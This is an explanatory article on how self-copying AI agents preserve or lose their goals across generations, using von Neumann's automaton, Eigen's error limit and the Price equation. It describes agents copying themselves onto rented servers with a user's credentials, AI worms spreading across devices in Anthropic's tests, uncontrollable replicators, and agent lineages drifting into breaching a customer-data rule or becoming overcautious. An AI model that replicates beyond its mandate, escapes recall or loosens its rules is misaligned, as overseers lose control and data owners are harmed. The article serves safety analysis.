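# Goal fidelity across generations of self-copying digital agents

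## What it means for a self-copying program to keep its goal

Goal fidelity is the degree to which a computer program's goal is preserved in the programs it creates. A program that can copy itself or build its own replacement may pass on its original goal, pass on an altered one, or be outnumbered by versions of itself that pursue a different goal. Mathematicians and biologists studied parts of this problem long before modern AI, using designs for self-reproducing machines and small programs that evolve inside a computer. The problem now also applies to AI agents, which are programs in which a language model plans and carries out tasks with little supervision.

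Suppose a software company tells a coding agent to maintain the company's code base and never touch customer data. The work piles up, so the agent starts copies of itself to share it, and those copies start further copies. Some months later, several hundred instances are running, and the company's staff started only the first. Any agent that another agent creates, by whatever method, is its successor. The first agent, called the founder, and all the agents descended from it make up a lineage.

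The loss of the customer-data rule is harder to notice than the loss of the instruction to maintain the code. If an instance stops maintaining the code, tests fail and somebody complains. An instance that has lost the customer-data rule may still do its daily work as well as before, or faster, so people may not notice until it opens a file the rule forbids.

### Three routes of inheritance

What a successor inherits depends on how its parent makes it. The most literal method is exact copying, in which the parent sends its weights and the code that runs them to another machine. Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that are set by training and determine how a model responds. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey (2023) treats the reproduction of an AI device as requiring only this kind of transfer of algorithms from the parent device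 to the offspring's.

Computers copy files almost without error, so material inherited this way can stay the same for a very long time. But a transfer may break off or corrupt a few numbers, or a parent may have to store the weights at lower numerical precision to fit them into a smaller memory, and the result is then only an approximate copy. Downloading can also introduce changes. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) describes an AI worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself, which could either carry its weights along or download them again from a public hub. A successor that downloads its weights inherits whatever the hub holds that day, regardless of its parent's own weights.

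Copying weights also requires enough memory to hold them. The largest models have to run in data centres, but Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that researchers at the AI company Anthropic got a 26-billion-parameter model running slowly across 15 Android TV boxes. The boxes cost about $55 each, and none had enough memory to hold the model alone.

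A parent can avoid the problem of size by leaving the weights where they are and starting a new instance with written instructions and notes. The essay *Personality self-replicators* describes a harmless case with OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running agents on top of a commercial or open language model. A user tells her agent to copy itself. The agent uses her credentials to rent a virtual server, installs the framework (which anyone can download), copies over the text files that define its personality, about 50 kilobytes in total, and starts the new instance. Even if an agent's accumulated history increased the total to a megabyte, the files would be a millionth of the size of a 500-billion-parameter model's weights and would upload in about a second.

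Much more can change here. The parent may copy its instructions word for word, but it may also summarise them, leave out what seems irrelevant to the job, or add lessons of its own. In the running example, an instance might start a successor with the note "fix the payments module, and stay out of the production database". This is a sensible handover, but it is narrower than the founder's rule, because customer data can also sit in backups, logs and test files. Later generations will then receive the narrower version.

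Notes affect what later generations can do. Nolan reports that in Anthropic's experiments, small models that left notes for later copies of themselves raised their success rate at setting up a working model on a device from 45% in the first generation to as high as 84% in later ones. These figures measure only skill, but the models would pass on their aims in the same notes.

The loosest of the routes is for the parent to train or design a new system. It might write the training examples, choose what the training process rewards, or change the architecture. The successor's weights are then new, and training has to recreate the goal in them. Suppose the founder trains a successor on the records of ten thousand maintenance jobs that it completed. The founder never touched customer data, so customer data hardly figures in the records. The successor can learn from them how to maintain code, and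 has next to nothing from which to learn the prohibition. (A careful designer would add examples of the agent refusing, but then has to think of the right ones.)

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that if AI systems become able to build their successors entirely, how people secure, monitor and shape those systems will matter much more. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80% of its merged code*, the report also warns that the occasional misalignment of current models (behaviour that conflicts with what their developers intended) could become more common and harder to understand as models build the next generation. This forecast concerns a process only partly under way, since writing most of a company's code still falls short of choosing what its next model will value.

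A real lineage can mix the routes. The coding agent might start instructed instances for a year and then train a replacement on their logs. A rule that survived every handover could still be lost in training.

### Stored goal and effective goal

The phrase "keeps its goal" can refer to two different things. The stored goal is the goal as encoded in whatever the parent copies: weights, code, instructions or notes. The effective goal is the outcome that an agent's behaviour actually promotes in its current environment. Goal fidelity concerns the effective goal, and goal drift is any change in it over time or generations, whatever the cause.

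The stored goal is easier to compare, since a computer can check two files bit by bit. Anyone can read a goal written as instructions, but a goal in a model's weights is spread over billions of numbers, and no current method can reliably extract it. An engineer can therefore be certain that two agents have the same stored goal without knowing what it is.

A program's effective goal can change in a new environment even if its stored goal stays identical. At the founder's company, all customer records sat in one database, which the founder's account had no permission to open. Now an exact copy, with the same stored goal, starts work on a server where earlier engineers used real customer records as test data, and where its account can open everything. The copy edits those records while repairing the tests. The founder had stayed away from customer data partly because of the rule in its goal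 and partly because it couldn't open the database, and the copy has only the rule.

Giving the same words to a more capable model can have a similar effect. *Personality self-replicators* points out that agents whose identity lies in text files can switch to a different model or provider, which changes the system interpreting the files but not the files themselves. Suppose an older model takes "never touch customer data" to mean leaving the customer database alone. A newer one might notice that the error logs contain customers' email addresses, stop opening the logs, and miss bugs that its predecessor would have fixed. Or it might conclude that "touch" means "alter", and that sending a copy of the records to an outside analysis tool is allowed. The company would probably consider the stricter of these new readings overcautious and the looser one a breach, and the stored goal alone does not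 determine which a successor will adopt.

Putting an archived copy of the founder into the descendant's situation can partly sort out such cases. If the founder also edits the test data, the goal was inherited intact but was underspecified from the start, and the new surroundings exposed this. If the founder stops and asks, something changed over the generations. An exact copy will almost certainly act as the founder does, because the two are the same program apart from any notes and memory they have gathered. Perfect inheritance therefore cannot guarantee goal fidelity. It can at most ensure that a descendant does what the founder would have done in the same situation, and nobody may ever have found out what that is.

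### Faulty transmission and unequal reproduction

Apart from changes in its surroundings, what a lineage inherits can change over the generations for two separate reasons. The first is faulty transmission, in which a successor receives something different from what its parent had. The second is unequal reproduction, in which every successor matches its parent but some parents leave more successors than others, so the mix changes.

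The two can look alike from outside, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose every instance of the coding agent leaves the same number of successors, and each handover carries a 1% chance of permanently losing the customer-data rule. The share of instances that still have the rule after *n* generations is 0.99ⁿ, which falls below one half at generation 69. Now suppose instead that every handover is perfect, but 1% of the instances read the rule loosely from the start and leave 10% more successors than the strict ones. The ratio of loose to strict instances starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each generation, so the loose ones are the majority by generation 49. In both cases, an auditor who samples the population finds that most of it has no effective rule about customer data, but better copying would fix the problem only in the first case.

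To tell whether a population changed through transmission or because some variants left more successors than others, the auditor has to compare instances with their own parents. Mismatches between parent and successor point to transmission. If every pair matches but the population has still changed, some variants have left more successors. This may be due to chance, which biologists call random drift and which matters most in small populations. It may also be due to selection, meaning that variants became more or less common because they differ in fitness. Fitness is the expected number of successors a variant leaves, and a fitter variant isn't necessarily more valuable to anyone. The loose readers in the example might be fitter because they work faster. They skip stripping personal details out of bug reports and close more tickets, so they receive more of the new work and start more copies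 to do it. This can happen even if neither the company's staff nor the agents want a looser rule.

Biologists usually state the conditions for evolution by natural selection as variation, heredity and differences in fitness. The members of a population have to differ, successors have to resemble their parents in the respects in which they differ, and the differences have to affect how many successors each leaves. The process stops if any of these conditions is missing. If all instances are identical, there is nothing to select. If one instance does well because it happened to land on a fast server, its successors on ordinary servers don't inherit the advantage. And if strict and loose readers leave equal numbers of successors on average, their shares of the population change only by chance.

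This reasoning does not depend on genes or cells. *Novelty and imitation within the brain* applies it to networks of neurons and holds that a Darwinian process can run in any material that supports replicating units, hereditary variation and selection. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, applies the idea to AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves evolve. It distinguishes breeder scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which systems reproduce on their own and the open environment determines which succeed. The coding agents start close to the breeder scenario because the company decides how to hand out work, but they would move towards the ecosystem scenario if they began renting their own servers.

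Text-based agents seem to meet the first two conditions easily. Mutation here means any heritable difference between parent and successor, accidental or designed, and it can be as simple as an edit to a file. *Personality self-replicators* notes that such agents can change freely and still function, and that they can also split and combine, so there are no sharp boundaries between kinds. Whether the variants differ in fitness depends on the setting, which is presumably why Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, want risk assessments to cover the agentic system around a model as well as the model. In the running example, the notes and the rules for assigning work would be enough for evolution to occur even if the model never changed.

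### Programs that have no goal to state

Much of the experimental evidence on long lineages comes from digital organisms, which are self-copying programs that mutate and compete for computer time inside a virtual machine (a simulated computer that keeps them from running anywhere else). The best-known systems are Tierra and Avida. A typical digital organism's code is a string of instructions that produces another copy of the string when the virtual machine runs it. No part of the code represents reproduction as something to achieve, although an observer may naturally describe the organism as trying to reproduce. The instructions are there because strings that lacked them left no copies. Such a program has an effective goal, meaning that its behaviour promotes an outcome, but no stored goal that could be separated from the rest of its code.

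Unlike a digital organism, the coding agent can state the customer-data rule, check a draft handover against it, and decline to start a successor whose instructions look wrong. So if mutation and selection wear away some behaviour in a population of digital organisms, it doesn't follow that they would wear away a goal that each generation can read and repair. But an agent that reasons about its goal can also arrive at a new interpretation of it and write that interpretation into its successors' notes, all in one generation and without any copying error.

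The arithmetic of populations does carry over. *Personality self-replicators* distinguishes the agents, which pursue goals and work around obstacles, from selection, which acts on the agents according to how well they spread. The loose readers in the earlier calculation would reach a majority at generation 49 whether they were language models or strings of machine code, as long as their 10% advantage persisted. The ability to reason about a goal helps against this only if the agents, or the people in charge of them, use it to change which agents reproduce.

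### Why the question is now practical

Anthropic published Zhou and Freeman's work on 12 October 2026, warning that small AI models may be months away from being able to replicate on cheap internet-connected devices. In a test that Nolan describes, the researchers planted an AI worm on one of eight simulated devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials, while smaller models managed individual steps but could not complete the full sequence. Zhou and Freeman estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, objected that the researchers' own software launched the worm, that its instructions told it to spread, and that the target machines required no login. These are good reasons to doubt that an uncontrolled replicator is imminent,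 but weaker reasons to doubt that a model can carry out the copying. ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026) quotes Anthropic's advice to prepare for a world where replicators are "here to stay". A population of them might double only every few days, but it would have no central off switch, so its makers could not recall it to correct a goal that had been wrong at release or had changed since.

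## Von Neumann's self-reproducing machine and the limit on copying errors

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out on paper what a machine would need to build another machine like itself. His design separates the parts a self-copying system needs for reproduction from those it doesn't, and a goal can easily be one of the unneeded parts. In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen derived the maximum length of a description that selection can preserve at a given rate of copying errors.

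### The design

Von Neumann started by asking how living organisms can have offspring as complex as themselves and, over long stretches of evolution, more complex descendants. This was puzzling because a machine tool must somehow contain a full description of its product as well as the means to assemble it, which makes the tool more complicated than anything it makes. By that reasoning, machines that build machines should get simpler with each generation.

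Von Neumann gave the answer in *General and Logical Theory of Automata*, the text of a September 1948 lecture, and in a slightly different form in lectures at the University of Illinois in December 1949. The philosopher Arthur Burks edited the Illinois lectures and an unfinished manuscript into *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966).

The setting is a large container in which about a dozen kinds of simple parts float around in unlimited numbers. They include rigid bars, "muscles" that contract, switches, and devices that weld or cut. A chain of bars can serve as a written description, with a side bar at a joint standing for a one and a bare joint for a zero. Von Neumann wrote φ(X) for the chain that describes a machine X. The self-reproducing machine has three units:

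- A, the constructor, reads any chain φ(X) and builds X out of loose parts, using up the chain as it goes.
- B, the copier, takes any chain and turns it into two identical chains.
- C, the controller, switches A and B on at the right times, then ties the products together and cuts them loose.

None of these units can reproduce by itself. But suppose the machine carries a chain that describes A, B and C. In the 1949 version, one cycle then runs as follows:

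1. The parent consists of A, B and C, with the chain φ(A+B+C) attached.
2. C switches on B, which turns the one chain into two.
3. C switches on A, which reads one of the chains and builds a second set of A, B and C. This destroys the chain that A reads.
4. C ties the remaining chain to the new machine and cuts both loose.

The new machine has everything its parent started with and can begin its own cycle. The parent has no chain left and can't repeat the process, although Burks notes that it could if B made three chains instead of two. In the 1948 version, A builds before B copies, and the parent keeps its original description.

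The chain can also describe extra machinery, which von Neumann called D in 1949. (This section uses the 1949 letters. In the 1948 lecture, D stands for A, B and C together, and the extra machinery is F.) A parent with the chain φ(A+B+C+D) produces offspring that contain A, B, C and D and carry the same chain. D can be anything, and reproduction doesn't use it. In the coding agent from the previous section, D would correspond to everything the agent does besides making successors, such as maintaining the code base and staying away from customer data.

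Von Neumann later moved the design from floating parts to an endless grid of square cells, each in one of 29 states, after the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam suggested that a grid would be easier to treat mathematically. Burks worked out how to complete this version. Pesavento's *An Implementation of von Neumann's Self-Reproducing Machine* describes the first working implementation, which he and R. Nobili got running in 1994 with a somewhat extended set of cell rules.

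### Why the machine uses its description twice

The constructor follows the instructions in the chain, and the copier duplicates the chain without interpreting it. The machine must use the chain in both ways to reproduce itself.

If the machine had no copier, A would still build a new A, B and C, but the new machine would have no chain and so no offspring. Adding the chain to its own description wouldn't fix this, because the description would then have to contain a description of itself, which would contain another, and so on without end. In the grid version, the machine has no room for a full description of itself. A machine that occupies a rectangle of *N* cells needs a description at least 2*N* + 12 cells long, because the description lists the state of every cell and puts a comma after nearly every entry. A copier solves the problem because a copier of fixed size can duplicate a chain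 of any length.

Without a constructor, the chains would multiply but nothing would be built from them. The lecture notes *Von Neumann and Natural Selection* quote the biologist Sydney Brenner, who drew the same distinction for genes. He said that the genetic script contains a description of the executive function, not the function itself.

Von Neumann rejected, for a practical reason, the more direct method of having the machine inspect its own body and copy what it finds. To find out what state a part is in, the copier has to stimulate it and watch the response. In a working machine, the stimulus may set off other parts and change the original while the copier is still reading it. A chain is inert, so reading it doesn't cause this problem. Von Neumann also suspected, but did not prove, that a method for deriving a full description from any running machine would lead to logical paradoxes.

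Ordinary software follows the same pattern. A computer can copy a weights file as data and later load it as a working model. However, a language-model agent that summarises its instructions for a successor interprets the text before passing it on. Von Neumann's copier can't introduce errors of interpretation, because it duplicates the chain without reading it as instructions.

### What an error does

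Von Neumann included the ability to pass on mutations in his definition of self-reproduction to exclude things like growing crystals, which are not usually considered self-reproducing. In the lectures, a mutation is a random change to one element anywhere in the machine or its chain, and its effect depends on where it occurs.

A change in the body of A, B or C usually ends the line by preventing the machine from completing a copy. If the fault is in C, for example, C may fail to switch on A and B at the right time. A change in the part of the chain that describes A, B or C takes effect one generation later. The parent works normally but builds a faulty machine, which is usually sterile, so the line ends with that machine.

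If the part of the chain that describes D changes, the parent builds a machine with sound A, B and C and an altered D, which von Neumann wrote as D′. The new machine carries the altered chain, and its copier duplicates it as accurately as it would have duplicated the original, so every later generation has D′. Damage to D itself, by contrast, affects only that machine, because its offspring get their D from the undamaged chain.

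A goal stored in D can therefore change without interrupting reproduction. If the chain encodes "never touch customer data" and an error removes "never", A, B and C will work as before. Nothing in the cycle compares the new D with the founder's. Serious errors in the reproductive machinery die out because their carriers leave no successors, but errors in D can accumulate indefinitely.

This argument depends on the clean division von Neumann designed between D and the rest of the machine. In a language model, the same weights may support both the skill of copying files and the disposition to leave customer data alone, so a random change to the weights could damage both. The division may also break down over generations. In *Von Neumann Redux*, McMullin and Hasegawa built the architecture inside Avida, a virtual world for digital organisms, and found that it was evolutionarily unstable and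 degenerated. They limit the result to their implementation in Avida, but it shows that the descendants of a von Neumann machine may not remain von Neumann machines.

D can also be changed on purpose. Von Neumann saw no difficulty in adding devices that rewrite the description according to what has happened to the machine during its life, and thought this might be a step towards an account of evolution. An agent that writes lessons into the notes for its successors does such rewriting routinely. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) uses the term "Lamarckian self-modification" for lineages that inherit what they acquire in this way. Deliberate edits may be far more frequent than accidental errors in such a lineage, so the error rate alone is not enough to estimate how fast its goal changes.

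### How complex a parent has to be

Von Neumann concluded that machines below a certain size can build only machines simpler than themselves, while larger ones can build machines at least as complex as themselves. He called this complexity "complication", meaning an object's "potentiality to do things", and admitted that he had no proper measure of it. He used the number of parts as a crude substitute and guessed that the minimum was in the millions, given one or two dozen kinds of simple parts, but added that he didn't have a good estimate.

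An increase is possible in this design because A builds whatever its chain describes, and that chain can be longer than the one that described A. Von Neumann left the source of better chains largely to mutation and natural selection.

How much a parent must pass on also depends on what the surroundings provide. Von Neumann remarked that a gene probably contains only some general cues, since it acts inside an existing organism. Likewise, the text files of the OpenClaw agent in the previous section are enough only because the framework and the language model already exist. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) similarly points out that copying a file requires an operating system that isn't in the file.

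Zhang and colleagues also extend the idea of a critical size to AI systems that improve themselves. They propose that a system can keep improving without outside help only if it can simulate its own operation and the changes it is considering, and they find that current language models do this only in part. They acknowledge that this is an analogy, because there is no single accepted measure of a language model's complexity. Von Neumann's minimum also concerns what a successor can do, and a successor with D′ in place of D might be as capable as its parent.

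### Eigen's limit

A description with millions of symbols can be miscopied in millions of places. Eigen studied how molecules could have copied themselves at the origin of life, before elaborate machinery for accurate copying existed. Wilke (2005), in *Quasispecies theory in the context of population genetics*, summarises Eigen's result as a limit on how much information a genome can store at a given mutation rate.

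The derivation is short. Let *u* be the probability of an error in copying one symbol, and let *L* be the number of symbols in the description. If errors strike each symbol independently, a copy is perfect with probability (1 − *u*)ᴸ. Let *s* be the factor by which the intact version outbreeds its mutants, so that it leaves *s* successors for every one that a mutant leaves. Of these, only *s*(1 − *u*)ᴸ are intact themselves. The intact version can hold its place in the population only if

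*s*(1 − *u*)ᴸ > 1.

Taking logarithms and solving for *L* gives *L* < ln *s* / [−ln(1 − *u*)]. For small *u*, −ln(1 − *u*) is almost equal to *u*, so the condition becomes

*L* < ln *s* / *u*, approximately.

If the intact version leaves ten times as many successors as its mutants and the copier gets one symbol in a thousand wrong, selection can maintain a description of at most about 2,300 symbols (ln 10 ≈ 2.3, divided by 0.001). For a description of fixed length, the same condition gives the error threshold, the mutation rate above which selection can no longer maintain that description in the population.

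One can also calculate what share of the population is intact once the proportions have settled down. The share is [*s*(1 − *u*)ᴸ − 1] / (*s* − 1), or zero if that is negative. For *s* = 10 and *u* = 0.001, the numbers are:

| Length in symbols | Chance of a perfect copy | Intact successors per mutant's successor | Long-run intact share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 9.05 | 89% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 3.68 | 30% |
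| 2,000 | 14% | 1.35 | 4% |
| 2,500 | 8% | 0.82 | 0% |

A description can therefore be well below the limit while most of the population carries a damaged version of it. At 1,000 symbols, less than half the limit, seven in ten members have at least one error. The intact version persists because it reproduces faster than the others, but an auditor who picked a member at random would probably get a damaged version.

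When copying errors exceed the limit, the intact version disappears. *The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* says that a finite population then drifts through the space of possible sequences. According to *Mathematical Models of Evolution and Replicator Systems Dynamics* (2026), the population no longer carries information about the fittest type, and the transition is sharper for longer sequences.

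Better copying raises the limit much more than a bigger reproductive advantage does. In the example, halving the error rate doubles the limit to about 4,600 symbols, while doubling *s* from 10 to 20 raises it only to about 3,000. With a 10% advantage (*s* = 1.1), the limit is 95 symbols.

*Quantitative Nonequilibrium Pathway from Fundamental Physics to the Emergence and Persistence* (2026) gives error rates of about one in a hundred to one in a thousand for molecules that copy themselves without proofreading, and maximum lengths of roughly 100 to 1,000 symbols. This is a well-known problem for the origin of life, because accurate copying requires machinery whose description would probably be too long for inaccurate copying to maintain.

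Von Neumann's machine has the same circular problem, because its chain has to include a description of B. If the chain had a million symbols and *s* were 10, B could make no more than about 2.3 errors per million symbols. If the machine had millions of parts, as von Neumann guessed, B would have to be at least that accurate.

### Applying the limit to a goal

Now suppose a goal does not affect how many successors its carrier leaves. Then *s* = 1, and since the logarithm of 1 is zero, the maximum length is also zero. Selection protects no part of such a goal, however short, so only accurate copying can preserve it.

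The loss can be quick. If a rule in D is 100 symbols long, the error rate is one in a thousand per symbol, and errors can't be undone, the whole rule has about a 90% chance of surviving one copying. After seven generations, fewer than half of the surviving machines still have it intact. The length of the rest of the chain doesn't affect this fraction, because errors in A, B and C are equally likely to stop machines with and without the rule.

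The goal does get some indirect protection if it is copied along with the reproductive machinery. B copies the whole chain with the same accuracy, and the lineage can survive only if B copies the long description of A, B and C very accurately. At 2.3 errors per million symbols, as in the example above, a 100-symbol rule would last about 3,000 generations before half the population had lost it. An agent's goal lacks this protection if it is copied separately. For example, an agent might copy its weights bit by bit, because a corrupted file may fail to run, but rewrite its instructions from memory at every handover.

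Digital copying can in principle be perfect. *Self-Replicating Language Models* notes that selection tends to lower mutation rates in organisms, but only down to a floor set by random drift and the resources that accurate copying requires. A language model can set its mutation rate, *u*, to zero, and some of the study's populations did. At *u* = 0, copying errors no longer limit the length of what can be copied, and checksums and error-correcting codes can bring ordinary file copying very close to this. The study predicts that replicators that copy their weights will limit their own evolution, because they benefit from accuracy and can switch mutation off.

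Counting errors symbol by symbol makes little sense for goals in rewritten text, since a summary can drop a whole clause at once. Eigen's condition still applies, because it requires only the probability *Q* that a handover leaves the goal unchanged. The condition is then *sQ* > 1. In the previous section's example of handovers that sometimes lose the customer-data rule, *Q* was 0.99. If agents that keep the rule leave 10% more successors than agents that have lost it, *sQ* is 1.10 × 0.99 = 1.089, and about 89% of the population will have the rule in the long run. An advantage of 1% is slightly too small to preserve the rule, because *sQ* is then 1.01 × 0.99 = 0.9999.

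Somebody would have to create that advantage, for instance by giving more work to agents that still have the rule. Otherwise, agents without the strict rule may well have the advantage, as the loose readers did in the previous section. Then *s* is below 1 for the strict version. General models of selection, such as the Price equation, cover this case.

### When the assumptions fail

Eigen's formula assumes a single best sequence, with all others equally bad. Real descriptions usually have many versions that work equally well. A rule about customer data can still work after a spelling mistake or a change of word order, so the relevant error rate counts only changes that alter what the agent does. *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* treats all RNA sequences that fold into the same shape as equally fit, and finds that networks of these equivalent sequences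 help maintain ribozymes despite copying errors. At high mutation rates, a slower-replicating type that tolerates errors can displace a faster one that doesn't, an effect known as survival of the flattest.

The formula also assumes that every mutant can reproduce. Wilke regards this as unrealistic, and cites a proof by Wagner and Krall for the claim that there is no error threshold if some mutants are lethal. The argument is that sterile mutants don't compete, so they can't crowd out the intact version. The claim seems too strong for a machine like von Neumann's. Errors in A, B and C are usually lethal, but machines with D′ are fertile and do compete. Lethal errors affect machines with D and D′ equally, so Eigen's condition still applies, with *L* as the length of D's description alone. A goal in D can therefore have an error threshold even though A, B and C have none.

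Lethal errors can still wipe out the whole population. Wilke distinguishes soft selection, in which the population's size stays constant and only relative fitness matters, from hard selection, in which the population shrinks if its members leave too few successors. Under hard selection, each machine must leave more than one working successor on average for its line to have a chance of lasting. Von Neumann's 1949 cycle with two chains leaves exactly one, because the parent gives away its only remaining chain. Any steady rate of lethal errors, however low, will eventually end such a line.

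Another assumption is that no error reverses an earlier one. This is nearly true of random errors in a long sequence, because a reversal requires the same symbol to change again, and to the right value. *Quasispecies Made Simple* notes that with such back mutation the best type survives beyond the threshold, but only because mutants keep turning back into it. Agents can reverse errors much more often than chance would, because they can look up the founder's original instructions. Suppose that in each generation 1% of the agents that have the rule lose it, and an auditor restores it to 5% of those that lack it. Then about 83% of the population will have the rule in the long run, even if it gives no reproductive advantage.

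Finally, the formula describes a very large population whose members have fixed fitness. In a small population, the last intact members may by chance leave no intact successors, and without back mutation or repair the loss is permanent. Biologists call repeated losses of this kind Muller's ratchet. At 2,000 symbols in the table, a population of 100 would contain about four intact members, few enough to be lost by chance even though the description is below the limit. Fixed fitness is also doubtful for agents that compete for the same jobs or servers, because one variant's advantage may depend on how common the others are. Wilke warns that the theory's conclusions don't apply in that situation.

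## Models of selection: how goals change even when copying is perfect

In the example of the coding agents, agents that read the customer-data rule loosely became the majority even though every handover was perfect. The Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, separates this kind of change from change caused by faulty transmission. The equation is exact, but it can't be used to predict anything until someone specifies who reproduces and how much. Two models from April 2026 specify this for AI systems. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (Harris, 2026) proves theorems about programs that design their own successors. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulates AI models that reproduce according to their scores on an alignment test.

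### The Price equation

Give every agent in the current generation a number *z* for the trait of interest. Here *z* is 1 if the agent has the founder's goal and 0 if it doesn't, so the average of *z*, written *z̄*, is the share of agents that have the founder's goal. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives the equation from three more quantities for each parent *i*:

- *q*ᵢ is the parent's share of the current generation.
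- *w*ᵢ is its relative fitness, which is its successors' share of the next generation divided by *q*ᵢ.
- Δ*z*ᵢ is the average trait of its successors minus its own trait.

The successors of parent *i* make up a share *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ of the next generation, and their average trait is *z*ᵢ + Δ*z*ᵢ. Adding this up over all parents gives the new average, and subtracting the old average gives the change:

Δ*z̄* = Σ *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ(*z*ᵢ + Δ*z*ᵢ) − Σ *q*ᵢ*z*ᵢ = [Σ *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢ*z*ᵢ − Σ *q*ᵢ*z*ᵢ] + Σ *q*ᵢ*w*ᵢΔ*z*ᵢ.

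Relative fitness averages 1, because the shares of the next generation add up to 1. The expression in square brackets is therefore the average of *w* times *z*, minus the product of their averages, which is the definition of a covariance. With E for an average over parents, the result is the Price equation:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*).

The covariance is the effect of selection. It is negative if agents with the founder's goal leave fewer successors than average, and zero if the goal does not affect reproduction. E(*w*Δ*z*) is the effect of transmission. It is zero if every successor matches its parent, and a mismatch has a larger effect if the parent has many successors. Frank (2026) derives the same split in fewer steps in *Causal attribution by the chain rule*. An average is a sum of shares multiplied by values, so it can change only if the shares or the values change.

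The derivation doesn't depend on genes or any particular way of copying, but because it is so general, the equation can't be used to forecast changes. Gardner mentions a complaint by van Veelen and colleagues that the equation is as empty as a footballer's plan to win by scoring more goals than the other team, and replies that a child learning the game needs to know exactly that. Both points apply to lineages of agents. An auditor can't use the equation to predict which goal will spread, but can use it to divide a change that has already happened into selection and transmission. Frank stresses that this split is only a description. A causal claim needs further assumptions, because agents with a certain goal may leave more successors for reasons unrelated to the goal.

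### A case with perfect copying

Suppose 90% of agents have the founder's goal and a fitness of 1.0, while the other 10% have a different goal and a fitness of 1.1. Every successor has exactly its parent's goal, so the transmission term is zero. Average fitness is 1.01, which makes the relative fitness of the founder's group 1.0/1.01, or about 0.990. The selection term is then

Cov(*w*, *z*) = 0.9 × 0.990 − 0.9 ≈ −0.009,

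and the share of agents with the founder's goal falls from 90% to about 89.1% in one generation.

With only two kinds of agent, this share describes the whole population, so one can apply the equation again to each new generation as long as the two fitnesses stay the same. Following the odds is easier, as with the loose readers. The odds here start at 1 to 9, so after *n* generations they are 1.1ⁿ/9, which exceeds 1 once *n* is greater than ln 9 / ln 1.1 ≈ 23.05.

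| Generation | Agents with the other goal per agent with the founder's | Share with the other goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 10% |
| 10 | 0.29 | 22% |
| 23 | 0.99 | 49.9% |
| 24 | 1.09 | 52% |
| 50 | 13.0 | 93% |
| 100 | 1,531 | 99.9% |

The second group is in the majority by generation 24.

Now suppose that copying is also slightly faulty, so that 1% of the successors of agents with the founder's goal lose it. In the first generation, the transmission term is then about −0.009 as well, and the share falls to 88.2%. Perfect copying would have prevented half of this 1.8-percentage-point drop, though someone who saw only the total might blame copying for all of it.

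A rare goal needs little extra time to take over. If only one agent in 10,000 had the other goal at the start, that goal would reach a majority in generation 97. This is only about four times as long as it would take from a start of one in ten, because the time depends on the logarithm of the starting odds. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, find the same logarithmic pattern in a model in which the environment changes and one agent in 10,000 already behaves in the best way for the new conditions. With their parameters, selection alone took about 145 generations to remove 99% of the growth the population was losing through outdated behaviour. This fell to 22 generations when the other agents could learn and pass on what they had learned, and to about six when each could also try out one variant of itself per generation. Learning and self-modification belong to the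 transmission term of the Price equation, so in a population of agents that revise themselves, that term may well be larger than the selection term.

Like Eigen's formula, these calculations assume a large population with fixed fitness. Rice (2008), in *A stochastic version of the Price equation*, notes that the equation is exact only in hindsight, because nobody knows in advance how many successors each individual will leave. A goal that starts with a single agent may vanish even if it has an advantage. If the number of successors follows a Poisson distribution (the usual pattern for independent chance events) with a mean of 1.1, the goal dies out about 82% of the time. Rice also shows that when two types have the same expected number of successors, a small population tends to move towards the type whose number varies less.

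### Harris's tree of programs

If the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself and successors match their parents, average fitness rises in every generation by the variance of fitness divided by its average. This is a version of R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection. In the case above, average fitness rises slowly from 1.01 towards 1.1 while the founder's goal disappears, so rising fitness is not evidence that a lineage is keeping its goal.

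Harris asks what happens to this theorem when successors differ greatly from their parents. Genetic mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, whereas an AI that designs its successor may make a large change in a particular direction, and its descendants are very unlikely to return to an earlier program. Harris therefore replaces random mutation with a directed tree. Each point on the tree is a program, each arrow leads from a program to one that it might design, and no path leads back. The tree is infinite because the model sets no limit on how complex a program can be.

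People and programs control different parts of the process. People set the fitness *f*ₘ of each program *m*, which is the amount of computing resources they allocate to its descendants. The program determines *Q*ₙₘ, the probability that it proposes program *n* as its successor, given that it proposes any successor at all. People can refuse to run what a program proposes, but they have no say in what it proposes. (This makes the model a breeder scenario in the sense of Müller and colleagues.) If *y*ₘ(*t*) is the quantity of program *m* at time *t*, the quantity of its successor *n* one generation later is

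*y*ₙ(*t* + 1) = *Q*ₙₘ *f*ₘ *y*ₘ(*t*).

Fitness does not have to rise in this model. The simplest tree is a single line, in which each program designs exactly one successor. With no alternatives to select between, fitness can follow any sequence of values, including one that falls to zero. A capable program might design a less fit one because, as Harris notes, a temporary loss of fitness could be a necessary step towards long-term success.

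A program's long-run success therefore depends on its whole line of descent. Let *Z*ₙ(*s*) be the total quantity of descendants that one unit of program *n* has after *s* generations. The lineage exponent of *n* is the limit of the *s*-th root of *Z*ₙ(*s*) as *s* grows, if that limit exists. It is the lineage's long-run growth factor per generation, or more exactly the geometric mean of the lineage's average fitness in each generation.

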